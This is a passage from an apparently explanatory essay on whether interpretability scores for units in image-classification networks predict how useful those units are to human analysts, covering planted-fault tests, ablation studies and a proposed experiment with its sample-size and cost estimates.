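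For some of the images in this second test, the researchers picked the ten units in the network's second-to-last layer that most increased the score of the affected class, and made synthetic images that activate them. On average over the 12 faults, people got more help from a method that alters the output of an image generator until it fools the network, without looking at single units. The experiment compares tools on a faulty model, so it doesn't show whether the units of a higher-scoring model would have been more useful.

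Planted faults also show a limit of unit scores. A unit that responds to frogs and smileys can get the same score as one that responds only to frogs if the probe images contain no smileys. An analyst would recognise the frogs, trust the unit and miss the fault. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, because networks tend to learn planted associations particularly strongly. Casper and colleagues present their test as only one source of evidence about a tool's usefulness.

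### Whether the model relies on its clearest units

Units that are easy to understand are most useful to an analyst if the model relies on them. Researchers can test whether it does by removing units and measuring how much worse the model performs.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's importance with its class selectivity, which is high when a unit responds much more to one class than to others. More selective units tended to be less important in early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers.

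Overall accuracy can hide a unit's importance. Zhou and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy but can sharply lower accuracy on a few classes. If a network has 1,000 equally common classes and removing a unit lowers accuracy from 80% to 40% on just five of them, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

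Class selectivity is also different from matching a concept. A unit that detects stripes can match that concept very well but have low class selectivity, because it responds to zebras, tigers and deckchairs. The unit-removal tests by Bau and colleagues in 2020 address the question more directly because they used concept labels. Units that were important for many classes tended to have a higher IoU, which gives some reason to think concept-matching units are worth studying, at least in that network.

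Removing a unit shows only whether a trained network relies on it. Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that it can't show whether the network had to learn such a unit. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they conclude that networks don't need to learn selective units and that having fewer of them can make a network more robust to corrupted images. The same may hold for units that match concepts, but testing this would require training networks in a way that discourages concept matching.

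These experiments suggest improving the scores by weighting each unit by the damage its removal causes, although none of them ranks models. Suppose model A's units average 0.85 but the ones it relies on most average only 0.70, while model B's units average 0.80 and its most important ones 0.82. An ordinary average puts A first, even though B is probably easier to analyse. The weighted average would put B first.

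### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies measured how well people could analyse models with different unit scores. A researcher could do this by planting faults in models that have already been ranked.

The models could come from 20 architecture families, with one high-scoring and one low-scoring model from each. The two models in a pair should have similar accuracy, so that accuracy doesn't explain a difference in results. The researcher would plant the same four faults in all 40 models and adjust the training until each fault works about equally often in every model, since a fault that works 98% of the time is easier to find than one that works 31%. This training could change the units, so the researcher would have to score the models again afterwards.

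Each participant would work on one model. Half of them would see its units, with example images and the units' effects on the output, and could also try images and see the labels. The other half could only try images and see the labels. All participants would do three things:

1. Choose the trigger of each fault from a list of eight.
2. Predict the model's label for new images, some of which contain a trigger.
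3. Switch off up to ten units to remove a fault while keeping accuracy on normal images. (Only the group that sees the units can do this.)

The main outcome would be how much more often people identify the trigger when they can see the units than when they can't. Without the group that can't see the units, a model could look more interpretable just because its faults are obvious from its outputs.

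The number of models matters more than the number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of $\rho$ at the usual significance threshold, a study needs about

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}\rho}\right)^2$$

models. Suppose the true correlation between score and benefit is 0.5, and the benefit varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 50 people in each group and four faults per person, the measured benefit for a model has a standard error of about 5 points. This noise lowers the expected correlation to about 0.45, which requires 37 models. Related models and correlated answers from the same person would raise the number somewhat, so 40 is a minimum.

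The experiment would need 4,000 participants. Paying them for 20 minutes each at $12 an hour, the rate Kim and colleagues paid, would cost $16,000 before fees. The study that compared nine models cost not much less. The researcher should also repeat the task with a few dozen professionals on the highest- and lowest-scoring models, because people who know how networks work may learn more from the units.

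If the measured correlation were 0, its 95% interval would run from about −0.31 to 0.31, which would rule out a strong link between the score and this kind of usefulness. The researcher could also compute the number of unique detectors, the MIS and the consensus score for all 40 models, and use the same data to see which one best predicts people's success.

### Using the scores as a filter in the meantime

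Until someone runs such an experiment, the best argument for the scores is that a program can compute them for millions of units in the time it takes to recruit people for a test of a few hundred. If people can't recognise even the images that activate a unit most, an explanation based on that unit is unlikely to help them. An analyst with limited time can therefore reasonably start with the units that score highest. This use also has the best evidence, because it relies on the MIS only to separate clear units from unclear ones.

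But filtering by score can remove the units that matter most. Suppose a unit responds to frogs and smileys, and this time the probe images include smileys. The unit will probably get a low score because its top images have little in common, and an analyst who looks only at high-scoring units will miss it. The removal experiments also give no general reason to assume that unclear units are unimportant. It is safer to use the scores to decide which units to look at first, and to check any low-scoring unit that strongly affects the prediction being studied.

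Using the scores to choose between models is riskier. Participants in HIVE said they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, even though the explanations had barely helped them spot mistakes. A high interpretability score could likewise lead people to accept a less accurate model for a benefit that nobody has measured.
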